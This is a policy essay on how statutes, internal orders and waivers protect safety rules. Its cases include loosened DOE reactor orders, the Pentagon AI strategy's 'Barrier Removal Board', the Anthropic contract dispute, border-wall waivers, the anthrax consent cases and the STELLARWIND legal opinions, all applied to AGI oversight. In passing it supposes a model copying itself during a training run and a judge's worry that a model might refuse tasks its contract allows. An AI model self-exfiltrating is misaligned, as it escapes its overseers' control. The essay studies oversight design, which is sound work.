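Four reactors met the deadline. According to the announcements in the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Unleashing Commercial Nuclear Power in the United States*, Antares Nuclear did so on June 4, Valar Atomics on June 18, Deployable Energy by July 1, and Aalo Atomics early on July 4 itself. The department described the Antares, Valar and Aalo tests as zero-power demonstrations, in which the chain reaction runs but produces almost no heat. Valar later produced tens of kilowatts of heat from a reactor in a tentlike structure in the Utah desert.

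Neither these announcements nor NPR's reporting mentions an accident, but that is weak evidence that the missing rules don't matter. A reactor that has run briefly at almost no power contains far less radioactive material than a power plant, so it hardly tests whether the protections the department removed are needed. The new orders also cut back on record-keeping and raised the dose a worker can receive before an official accident investigation must begin, so a small accident is now less likely to become public.

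Supporters of the program have a reasonable case. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the program, told NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) that building small reactors was much better than talking about them, which the industry had done for 40 years. The department considers the deleted requirements unnecessary and denies that it has compromised safety. Even Huff, who wanted a public debate about the changes, agrees that operators have sometimes applied the radiation principle too strictly and that the government should reconsider it. Less concrete shielding would also make a reactor cheaper.

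Lyman answers that the race was mostly public relations and that a working test reactor isn't a power reactor that can make electricity safely. Other critics think the rewrite may not have saved much time. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, said that contractors had learned how to comply from the detailed orders, and that vaguer ones could leave them unsure. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said the old orders had also set out the steps companies needed to take to obey other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, which still applies. A company that follows only the new order on sewers could break the act without realizing it.

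The looser rules may also affect reactors outside the program. Any company that wants to sell electricity still needs an NRC license, but on October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from Energy Department and military demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). There are good reasons to use data from a reactor that has run, but companies produced some of this data under orders that the public had no chance to question. The Union of Concerned Scientists had also warned in January that the NRC had agreed to narrow its later reviews. An AI regulator that accepted a military project's test results for a commercial model would have the same problem.

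### The Pentagon's list of blockers

The reactor staff had to rewrite their orders one at a time. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a general way around such rules in an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The strategy describes military AI as a race and directs staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment normally means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, but the strategy neither defines the word nor limits how imperfect the alignment may be.

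Hegseth's strategy lists testing and evaluation, certification, and authorizations to operate (the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a military network) among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and receives the monthly progress reports on the strategy's priority projects, so the same official is responsible for both waivers and speed. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

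Because the board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, a requirement's legal rank matters more than its content. The directive on autonomous weapons is an internal order, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. It could not waive the section of the 2026 defense authorization act that requires the department to develop testing procedures for AI. But the procedures themselves would probably be internal documents, so the board could keep them on file to satisfy the statute and still excuse a particular model from the test. It is less clear whether the board could waive published regulations. They aren't statutes, but courts generally require an agency to follow its own regulations until it changes them, even if an internal memorandum allows otherwise.

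A separate target makes waivers more likely. The strategy calls for the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. If a safety test took six weeks, the department could not meet that target unless testing began before the release.

Hegseth argues for hurrying because commercial models improve so fast that troops using a model months or years old are at a disadvantage. Some approvals are surely slower than necessary. But Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, criticizes the strategy for treating speed and governance as a zero-sum tradeoff. In her view, it turns oversight from a baseline into something officials can negotiate away. She also points out that the department is losing contracting staff through retirements, buyouts and layoffs while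 asking those who remain to exercise more judgment. Deciding which tests to waive requires people who can tell which ones matter, and Tillipman thinks the department will have fewer of them.

In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the department's AI strategy to conflict with ordinary commercial safety guardrails and suggests that companies may have to consider separate product strategies for the military. A lab could then apply its strictest safeguards to the model it sells to the public and weaker ones to the model the Pentagon uses.

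### The consent rule of 1953

The reactor orders and the AI strategy both loosened rules. Even a strict internal order can have little effect, as happened with the Pentagon's rule on human experiments in the 1950s.

On February 26, 1953, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a memorandum on research into defense against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It adopted the Nuremberg Code, the principles that American judges had set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors. Researchers could use only volunteers who understood what would happen to them. Wilson went further than the code by requiring written, witnessed consent, and he required the secretary of the service concerned to approve experiments. Few American hospitals had a rule that strict. But the memorandum was top secret and stayed classified until 1975.

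President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994 to investigate the government's Cold War research on people. In its 1995 report, the committee found that the Pentagon had applied the memorandum unevenly. The Army turned it into its own instructions, and the Army surgeon general applied similar principles to some outside research. But the committee found little evidence that anyone had passed the memorandum on to those running human experiments at atomic bomb tests. Some of these experiments used volunteers, so researchers met part of the requirement, perhaps without knowing it existed.

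A clearer breach occurred in chemical weapons research. In 1958 James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered for what he thought was a test of protective clothing, and the Army secretly gave him LSD. The memorandum had covered such research for five years, but Stanley could not have appealed to it because he had no way of knowing about it.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program, had a similar problem earlier. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson (no relation to the later defense secretary), wrote letters setting conditions for experiments on patients, including consent. The committee found little sign that the agency had systematically told its researchers about these conditions.

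The low legal rank of these rules only partly explains why they failed. A public internal order might have worked much better than a secret one, since researchers would have heard of it and soldiers could have cited it. Even a statute can fail if nobody checks on the laboratories. But the legal form made the secrecy easy. Wilson could issue a binding policy to three military services without publishing it. Congress can attach classified annexes to its bills, but it normally publishes its statutes. In 1984, 31 years after Wilson's memorandum, Congress put a consent requirement for the Pentagon's research into permanent law, though it later added a waiver for some emergency medical research.

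An AGI project could easily repeat the mistake of not telling people about a good rule they need to apply. Suppose its director signs a classified order requiring researchers to stop a training run if the model tries to copy itself elsewhere. One night, an engineer at a contractor's data center sees signs of this. Unless someone has told the engineer about the order, the run will probably continue until morning.

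### Anthropic's two limits

Contracts avoid this difficulty because both sides have read the terms. The best evidence on how well contract limits hold up comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its AI model, Claude.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the usage policy for the military always contained limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The company might never have found out if an officer had ignored them.

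For a long time the Pentagon did not object to the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the fall of 2025, they began discussing a much wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

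Hegseth's January strategy turned the demand into general policy by giving the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

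The Pentagon issued two formal designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to sue in two courts, which have so far disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked the designation while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit appeals court | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Refused to block the designation, but sped up the case |
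| August 27 | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Found the designation unlawful |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit appeals court | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had violated the statute, which required him to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The record did not show which alternatives the department had considered. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors. Lin gave weight to a March 4 email in which the under secretary who had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable risk told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal.

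The D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to accept the Pentagon's fears. Judge Gregory Katsas thought it reasonable to worry that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had stressed that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it. Both findings can be true, because a company could build a refusal into the next version before delivering it. When the appeals court declined to intervene in April, it had weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

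On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

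The Pentagon's objection to such limits has some force even if its punishment of Anthropic was illegal. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that, at one meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them for permission to make an exception. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable, and voters might understandably not want a company to settle questions about warfare.

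The limits have little protection, whoever wins in court. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not force the military to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. A contract limit restricts the use of one company's product, and the customer can switch to another company. The limits in this case lasted as long as they were little burden to the Pentagon. Civilian agencies may also refuse such limits, since the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a license for "any lawful government purpose" (Subject to Inquiry, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026).

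The new "any lawful use" clauses make statutes more valuable. They permit an untested training run as long as no statute prohibits it. If Congress prohibited training above a certain size without a completed safety test, an untested run above that size would no longer be a lawful use, and a contractor could refuse to take part without breaking its contract.

### Dividing a requirement between ranks

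These cases favor putting the central prohibition in a statute. Hegseth's strategy does not let the Barrier Removal Board waive statutory requirements, and the Energy Department had no power to change the Clean Water Act when it rewrote its own orders. But the statute's definitions need as much care as the prohibition. Whether the 1974 reactor statute applies depends partly on why someone operates the reactor, which left room to argue that a commercial company's prototype was a research reactor. An AI statute would be harder to avoid if it covered any training run above a stated size, whether the government called the run research, defense or a demonstration.

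A serious objection to putting everything in a statute is that tests for dangerous AI capabilities go out of date quickly, and Congress might take years to replace a test that models had learned to pass. A bad test with the force of law could even displace a better one. It therefore makes sense to leave the technical details to a regulation or an internal order, though these would have the same weakness as the reactor orders, which staff could cut back without any change to the laws above them.

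Congress could deal with much of this by controlling how the lower rule changes. The statute could let an agency tighten a test immediately but delay any weaker version until 60 days after publication. Congress would have to apply this explicitly to military projects, because of the exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act. If a change involved classified details, the agency could send the full text to its congressional oversight committees and publish a summary. A rule like this in 2025 would have given outsiders two months to object before the first reactor company could rely on the Energy Department's new security requirements, though it would not have stopped the department from deleting the old ones.

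A contract can still supplement the statute, for instance by requiring the company to give every engineer on a training run the test rules and the name of the person to call. If both sides later agreed to delete that clause, the statutory duty behind it would remain.

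## Decide who may waive the rule, and on what terms

When a statute lets an official waive a safety requirement, the protection that remains depends on the terms of the waiver, which vary widely. Section 102(c) of the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996 lets the secretary of homeland security set aside any law that would slow the construction of border barriers. Under section 1107 of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, the military must get the consent of troops on a military operation before giving them a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't approved, unless the president personally waives the requirement.

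The Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* (2023) sets out the terms of the border waiver. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* contains the terms of the drug waiver and a 1999 executive order that added to them.

| Term | Border barriers, section 102(c) | Unapproved drugs, 10 U.S.C. 1107(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The homeland security secretary, in the secretary's "sole discretion" | The president; the defense secretary must make any request personally |
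| What the waiver covers | "All legal requirements" | Consent to a particular drug in a particular military operation |
| Finding | The waiver is necessary for "expeditious construction" | In writing, that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security |
| Notice | Publication in the Federal Register | Leaders of both parties on the defense committees; under the executive order, also the public, as far as classification allows |
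| Duration | No limit | No limit in the statute; at most one year under the executive order |
| Courts | Constitutional claims only, with no appeal except to the Supreme Court | No special restriction |

### More than fifty waivers for the border wall

When Congress created the border waiver in 1996, it let the attorney general, who was then in charge of border enforcement, waive only the Endangered Species Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before building. But a fence planned near San Diego also conflicted with California's program for protecting its coast. In the REAL ID Act of 2005, Congress extended the waiver to every legal requirement and restricted court challenges to its use.

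The Congressional Research Service reported that the government had used the power more than thirty times by October 2023. Notices from 2025 and 2026 add at least 21 waivers, not counting an amendment and a corrected reprint, bringing the total above fifty. AILA's *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall* (2025) lists nine that took effect on October 15, 2025, one for each Border Patrol sector on the Mexican border. Earthjustice Action, a campaign group that opposes the wall, said the department had never before waived laws for every sector at once.

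Those nine waivers set aside contracting laws. Another waiver, issued for Texas in December 2025, covered the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act, and laws protecting migratory birds and historic sites, according to PRIA's *DHS Skips Rules to Speed Up Texas Border Wall Construction*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that the department has also waived the Administrative Procedure Act. In June 2026, the department waived the law governing national parks for work in Big Bend National Park in Texas. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Waives Environmental Laws to Blast Border Barriers, Roads* (2026) calls this the first time the government had set aside so many environmental laws in a national park.

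The secretary needs little justification for a waiver. To support a September 2025 waiver in California, the department cited border crossings over a period that included a historic high but left out that the July figure was a historic low, inewsource (2025) reported. In July 2026, the department waived environmental laws for a stretch of the Rio Grande before officials had specified what they would build there, according to Texas Public Radio's *DHS waives environmental laws for border barriers and roads from Big Bend* (2026).

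Even an administration that opposed the wall used the waiver power. On October 5, 2023, President Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, waived requirements under 26 statutes for 20 miles of barriers, while repeating that a border wall was "not the answer." Congress had set aside money for the barriers in 2019, and the department had to commit the money before it expired, but that duty did not require Mayorkas to waive the environmental laws.

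Waivers also stay in force after the officials who signed them leave office. As of October 2023, the government had rescinded only one. The Texas Observer reported that builders began the first new walls of President Trump's second term, near two small towns in South Texas, under waivers from his first.

Congress wanted the barriers, so it may have intended the secretaries to issue waivers often. It has required at least 700 miles of fencing since 2007, and in 2025 it provided $46.5 billion for more. A Congress that wanted AGI quickly could copy section 102(c), which should worry anyone relying on Congress to protect an AGI safety test. If the energy secretary could waive "all legal requirements" that delayed a training run, the safety test would presumably be one of them.

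### What judges could do about it

Opponents of the wall have argued that Congress gave away its power to make law, that the secretary was in effect repealing statutes, and that the waivers violated the rights of the states. By October 2023, every constitutional challenge had failed. Some challengers also argued that the secretary had exceeded the powers the statute granted. In a 2018 California case, the judge found the department's broad reading of those powers plausible and deferred to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Decision May Help Pave the Way* explains.

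Local governments have done no better. In 2026, a development district in Presidio, Texas, asked for details of a plan to put 30-foot steel panels on a flood levee. The border agency refused, citing national security. A judge ruled that Congress clearly had not meant to limit the secretary's waiver authority (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The challengers in Big Bend, a river guide, a group restoring an old adobe church and the Center for Biological Diversity, got further. Their *Plaintiffs' Emergency Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order or Preliminary Injunction* (2026) said the government had promised at least 30 days' notice before disturbing ground in the national park, then gave them only a few days. Bulldozers were at work there in early August. After protests from both political parties, the border agency paused the work until September 30.

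On October 2, 2026, a federal judge stopped the work. Section 102 authorizes barriers "in areas of high illegal entry", but Big Bend has the lowest rate of migrant apprehensions on the southern border, according to ABC News' *Court clears the way for border wall construction in Texas's Big Bend* (2026). The judge found that Congress probably hadn't clearly authorized such broad waivers there. She applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great consequence.

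The Supreme Court suspended her order on November 9, after it had held up construction for 38 days. Only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. Silverman (2026) reports in *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build* that the majority thought the government "exceedingly likely to prevail" because the statute allows only constitutional claims, and the major questions doctrine doesn't produce one. The majority also accepted that the delay was costing the government nearly $500,000 a day. The suspension lasts until the Court declines to hear the case or decides it, so the challengers could still win.

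The statute sets a condition on where barriers belong, but under the Court's reasoning, an opponent can't ask a judge simply to check whether the secretary met it. An AGI law that allowed waivers "only when a rival is close to overtaking the United States" would have the same defect if Congress copied the restriction on courts, because the official who wanted the waiver would also decide how close the rival was.

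### The right to refuse an unapproved drug

Congress made it harder to waive troops' consent to investigational drugs after experience with an easier waiver. In 1990, as the United States prepared for the Gulf War, the FDA issued a rule that let its commissioner waive consent if he decided that getting it was not feasible. Congress gave that decision to the president in October 1998, and the FDA revoked its old rule eight years after the war ended (FDA, 1999). Congress let existing waivers continue only if the defense secretary personally justified them again and the president agreed in writing.

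A presidential waiver removes only the need for consent. The Pentagon must still tell each person in writing, before the first dose, that the drug is unapproved, why they are getting it and what side effects it may have. It must also record the dose in their medical file.

The executive order of 1999 makes the defense secretary's request quite demanding. For a chemical or biological threat, the secretary must estimate how likely an enemy is to use the weapon and how badly it would affect someone exposed to it. The FDA commissioner must assess the evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and two White House advisers give the president a joint opinion. But a president could revoke the order, including these steps and the one-year limit, on the same day as signing a waiver.

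### The anthrax injunctions

The Pentagon began compulsory anthrax vaccination in 1998. Some troops refused because they feared side effects, and the military punished them or forced them out, according to *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota. Six people, some of them service members and others civilian contract workers, eventually sued.

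The FDA had licensed the vaccine decades earlier, but the plaintiffs argued that the agency had never specifically approved it against inhaled anthrax, the form soldiers would face in an attack. If they were right, the vaccine was unapproved for this use, and the Pentagon needed either their consent or a presidential waiver, neither of which it had.

On December 22, 2003, Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled for the plaintiffs in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003) and stopped the compulsory shots. Within days, the FDA published a final rule declaring the vaccine safe and effective against inhaled anthrax. Sullivan lifted his injunction in January, little more than two weeks after issuing it, though in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2004) he called the timing of the FDA's rule "arguably highly suspicious".

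Because the FDA had reclassified the vaccine, the Pentagon could continue as before even though nobody had waived the consent requirement. But on October 27, 2004, Sullivan threw out the FDA's rule because the agency hadn't given the public a proper chance to comment. He ruled that until the FDA lawfully classified the vaccine, the Pentagon could not vaccinate anyone without their consent or a waiver. The Pentagon suspended the program.

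President George W. Bush could have restarted mandatory vaccination of troops by signing a written finding, but he didn't. Perhaps he didn't want to order troops to take a vaccine that a court considered unapproved, or perhaps his lawyers preferred another route.

### The first emergency authorization

The other route was a new power called emergency use authorization, which lets the FDA allow a medical product without ordinary approval during a declared emergency. The FDA later used it for the first Covid-19 vaccines. Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018) dates the military provision to November 24, 2003, four weeks before Sullivan's first injunction, so Congress did not create it to get around him. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 extended the power.

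The Pentagon asked for an authorization on December 10, 2004, and the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, declared an emergency on January 14, 2005, according to CIDRAP's *FDA issues emergency order on military anthrax shots*. Under the new law, section 1107 did not apply to products authorized this way, but Congress had written a replacement, section 1107a. Its text, which the regulation tracker PRIA reproduces, still lets only the president take away soldiers' option to refuse, and only with a written finding about national security.

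The authorization therefore required the Pentagon to make the shots optional. On April 6, Sullivan changed his injunction to allow voluntary vaccination, without deciding whether the authorization was lawful. The Pentagon announced on May 3 that it was ready to resume vaccinations, CIDRAP (2005) reported.

Meanwhile, the FDA went back and asked for comments. On December 19, 2005, almost 14 months after Sullivan's second ruling, it again classified the vaccine as safe and effective. This ended the injunction by its own terms, and the D.C. Circuit (2006) found the government's appeal moot. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would again require the shots for troops in the highest-risk areas.

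From October 2004, then, the Pentagon followed the consent rule even though it hampered the program, and the FDA later changed the vaccine's status openly. But before that ruling, the Pentagon had been giving compulsory shots for about six years, on the view that the rule didn't apply. If that was a bypass, as the court's decision implies, correcting it took longer than the whole effort to build the atomic bomb.

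The FDA's eventual conclusion also suggests that the old shots had not been especially dangerous. No enemy attacked American troops with anthrax during the suspension, so the Pentagon never learned how much harm its delay could have done.

### The terms that made the difference

Who made the decision probably mattered a good deal. The homeland security secretary is responsible for building the wall, so a waiver makes the secretary's job easier. A president who waives soldiers' right to refuse a drug has to defend that choice to them and their families. But a president might be an AGI project's strongest supporter, and then a presidential signature would be a weaker check than it was for vaccines. It would also help to copy the FDA's role by requiring an independent technical body to describe the missing test, and how much it is likely to matter, before the president decides.

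The required finding limited the waivers less than one might expect. Almost any law that takes time to obey interferes with "expeditious construction". "National security" isn't much stricter, and Congress removed two narrower grounds from section 1107 in 2004. The drug waiver stays small because it covers only one drug in one operation, while a border waiver can cover dozens of laws over more than 100 miles.

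For AI, the natural equivalent would be a waiver of one named test for one named training run. A one-year limit is reasonable for a military operation, but it would be far too long for a laboratory that trained a new model every three months, because four models could go untested under a single waiver. The waiver should end with the run, and a request for another should include whatever the project learned from that run.

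Public notice of a waiver is useful mainly when someone can act on it. The border waivers are published in the Federal Register, which is more openness than a classified AGI project would offer. But readers can do little except complain. By contrast, the leaders of the defense committees could hold a hearing or cut off money after a drug waiver. They would need notice of a training run before it started, because the model might already exist by the time they held a hearing six weeks later.

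Access to court had the clearest effect. Six people stopped a Pentagon program because section 1107 left ordinary lawsuits available, while the Big Bend challengers faced a clause written to block such lawsuits. The comparison is imperfect because a soldier facing a compulsory injection is a more sympathetic plaintiff than a park visitor. An AGI project might not have an obvious plaintiff.

### Whether to allow a waiver at all

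The usual objection to avoiding these problems by banning waivers is that officials who face a real emergency will break the rule, and that the breach will do more damage than a waiver would have. The standard example is Abraham Lincoln, who suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, in April 1861, when Congress was out of session and rebels were threatening Washington. The Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion, but the clause is in the article on Congress. Lincoln later asked whether he should have let all the other laws fail in order to keep that one. Congress didn't authorize suspension until March 1863.

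Suppose a hostile state's AI system is attacking American hospitals and power stations, and the only model that might stop it is two weeks from finishing its safety test. If the law allowed no exception, the president would probably order the model's use anyway, which would give officials a precedent for ignoring the test next time. A waiver would at least record who approved the exception and when.

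One argument against easy waivers is that they soon become the normal procedure. According to the Texas Observer, none of the hundreds of miles of border wall built since 2008 had to comply with the laws that the government waived. Waivers from the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could also become routine. Even the FDA's 1990 rule, written for one war, remained in effect for almost nine years.

Both arguments seem partly right, and they are compatible. The hospital emergency justifies a waiver that a president can sign within hours, but not one that a program manager can sign or one that covers next year's models. A quick waiver need not be easy to use if the president has to put the reasons in writing and the project has to finish the test while the model is running.

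Making a waiver harder to get also gives officials more reason to interpret the law so that they don't need one. In the anthrax case, the Pentagon never asked for a presidential waiver during six years of compulsory shots, because its lawyers maintained that the vaccine was already approved.

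## Guard against secret reinterpretation of the law

The troops who refused the anthrax vaccine could challenge the Pentagon's reading of the law because they knew what it was. In two other programs, which began after September 11, 2001, government lawyers explained in classified opinions why a statute did not bar the program. One statute dealt with wiretapping and the other with torture. Congress had repealed neither, and most members did not know how the executive branch was reading them.

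The opinions came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). An OLC opinion binds the rest of the executive branch and protects the people who rely on it. Federal prosecutors work for the same department, and they would have trouble convicting an interrogator for something the department had called legal in writing. A favorable opinion is therefore nearly as useful to a program as a waiver.

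### A strict law on wiretapping

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after the Senate's Church Committee had exposed decades of spying on Americans. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government normally had to show a special court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of such surveillance and made it a crime for officials to conduct surveillance that the law didn't authorize. Even after a declaration of war, FISA let the government wiretap without a court order for only 15 days.

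On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to carry out surveillance inside the United States without seeking court approval, under the cover name STELLARWIND. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. Their public findings are in the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009). A classified volume from the same offices (2009) has more detail. A censored version of that volume became public only after the New York Times sued, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General announced in April 2015.

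The NSA intercepted international calls and emails when it believed that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. It also collected telephone and Internet metadata in bulk (records of who contacted whom and when, but not the contents). Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, thought FISA was too slow for this. Applications passed through several agencies, and even in an emergency, the attorney general had to make sure the surveillance would satisfy the court.

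That was a reasonable argument for changing the law, and Congress seemed willing. In the days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment letting the president order such surveillance without a court. The NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House on September 20 to ask whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no record of a reply. In October, after the secret program had begun, Congress amended FISA in other ways through the USA PATRIOT Act.

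### John Yoo's argument

The legal opinion came after the program began. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. John Yoo, a deputy at OLC, wrote the office's first opinion directly supporting it, which is dated November 2, four weeks later.

Yoo began with the courts' rule of avoiding any reading of a statute that makes it constitutionally doubtful. He thought Congress's power to restrict a president's surveillance of an enemy in wartime was doubtful, so FISA should be read as a restriction only if Congress had clearly said so, and in his view it hadn't. He treated FISA as a "safe harbor", a procedure that guaranteed a wiretap was legal but that the president didn't have to use. If Congress had meant FISA to be exclusive, Yoo argued, FISA was unconstitutional to that extent, because the Constitution makes the president commander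 in chief. This left only the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and Yoo considered these searches reasonable because no government interest is more compelling than national security.

The same argument would work against almost any safety statute. Suppose Congress prohibited large training runs until a test was completed, and the president wanted the military to start a run before then. A lawyer could write that Congress had not clearly meant to restrict weapons development in an emergency, and that even if it had meant to, it lacked the power.

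Yoo's view of presidential power has some support. For decades before 1978, presidents had ordered warrantless wiretaps to gather foreign intelligence. In November 2002, the appeals court that reviews FISA cases said that it took this power for granted and that FISA "could not encroach" on it, though it did not have to decide the point.

The case against Yoo's opinion rests largely on what he left out. He claimed that Congress had not clearly addressed wartime surveillance but never mentioned the 15-day clause, which clearly addresses it. Nor did he discuss *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. An opinion that overrides a statute has to address that argument,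 even if the lawyer writing it thinks Jackson was wrong. In January 2009 Steven Bradbury, who ran OLC at the end of the Bush administration, wrote that Yoo's claim about FISA was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

The argument is even weaker for an AGI project. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, make rules for the armed forces and decide what the government may spend money on. A condition on a program Congress funds is easier to defend than a limit on how a commander watches an enemy.

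### Three readers at the Justice Department

OLC normally has other lawyers check its opinions, and one who knew FISA would very likely have asked about the 15-day clause. Yoo acknowledged in his opinion that it had not gone through the usual review because of its sensitivity and the lack of time. Bush personally decided which Justice Department officials could know about the program. Before Yoo left in May 2003, only three officials outside the FBI knew about it: Yoo, Ashcroft and James Baker, the department's lawyer for FISA applications. Jay Bybee, the head of OLC and Yoo's boss, was not among them. Ashcroft asked for his deputy to have access, but the White House didn't agree.

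Jack Goldsmith, who later took over OLC, wrote in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that even the NSA's lawyers were not allowed to see the analysis of what their agency was doing. The surveillance court's presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, was shown a letter from Yoo with much the same reasoning, but she had to read it at the White House and leave it there.

Each authorization expired after 30 to 60 days, but this seems to have been a weak safeguard. Bush signed 43 of them between October 2001 and December 2006. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing its purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, that recommended continuing the surveillance. If a draft wasn't compelling, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more about the threat. The staff called these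 documents the "scary memos", and no director ever declined to sign one.

The renewals failed as a check because officials were asking whether al-Qaeda was still dangerous, and it was. A monthly renewal for an AGI project would fail in the same way if officials asked only whether China was still racing to build AGI. But the expiry dates were useful in one respect, because they meant the program regularly needed somebody's signature.

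### The refusal of March 2004

Patrick Philbin, who took over Yoo's work on the program, noticed the missing clause and told Ashcroft in August 2003 that the analysis had problems. Goldsmith became head of OLC in October, and Philbin had to press the vice president's lawyer, David Addington, before Goldsmith got access to the program on November 17. They found that Yoo had misdescribed some of the NSA's activities, so his opinions could not support those activities even if his theory was right. Still, they advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program while they worked on a new analysis.

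The next authorization was due to expire on March 11, 2004. On March 4, Ashcroft agreed with his new deputy, James Comey, that there were legal problems, and was taken to hospital later that day with severe pancreatitis. Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House on March 6 that certain activities had to stop. On March 9, by Comey's account, Vice President Dick Cheney warned him that refusing to certify the program would risk thousands of lives. Comey, then acting attorney general, refused.

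On the evening of March 10, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card brought the authorization in an envelope to Ashcroft's bed in intensive care. Ashcroft described his objections, then said they didn't matter, because Comey was the attorney general.

Bush signed the document the next morning anyway, and in it he now claimed explicitly that his powers as commander in chief displaced FISA. Gonzales certified it in Comey's place. No law required the attorney general's signature, so the program could continue without it. Goldsmith advised Comey that the president's decision bound the whole executive branch, and Comey let the FBI keep taking part.

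The prospect of resignations worked better than the refusal to sign. Comey and Goldsmith had drafted resignation letters. The FBI director, Robert Mueller, wrote his by hand at about 1:30 a.m. on March 12 and told Bush later that day that he was considering leaving. Comey thought much of his staff would resign too. On March 17, Bush decided to stop some of the disputed activities and change others.

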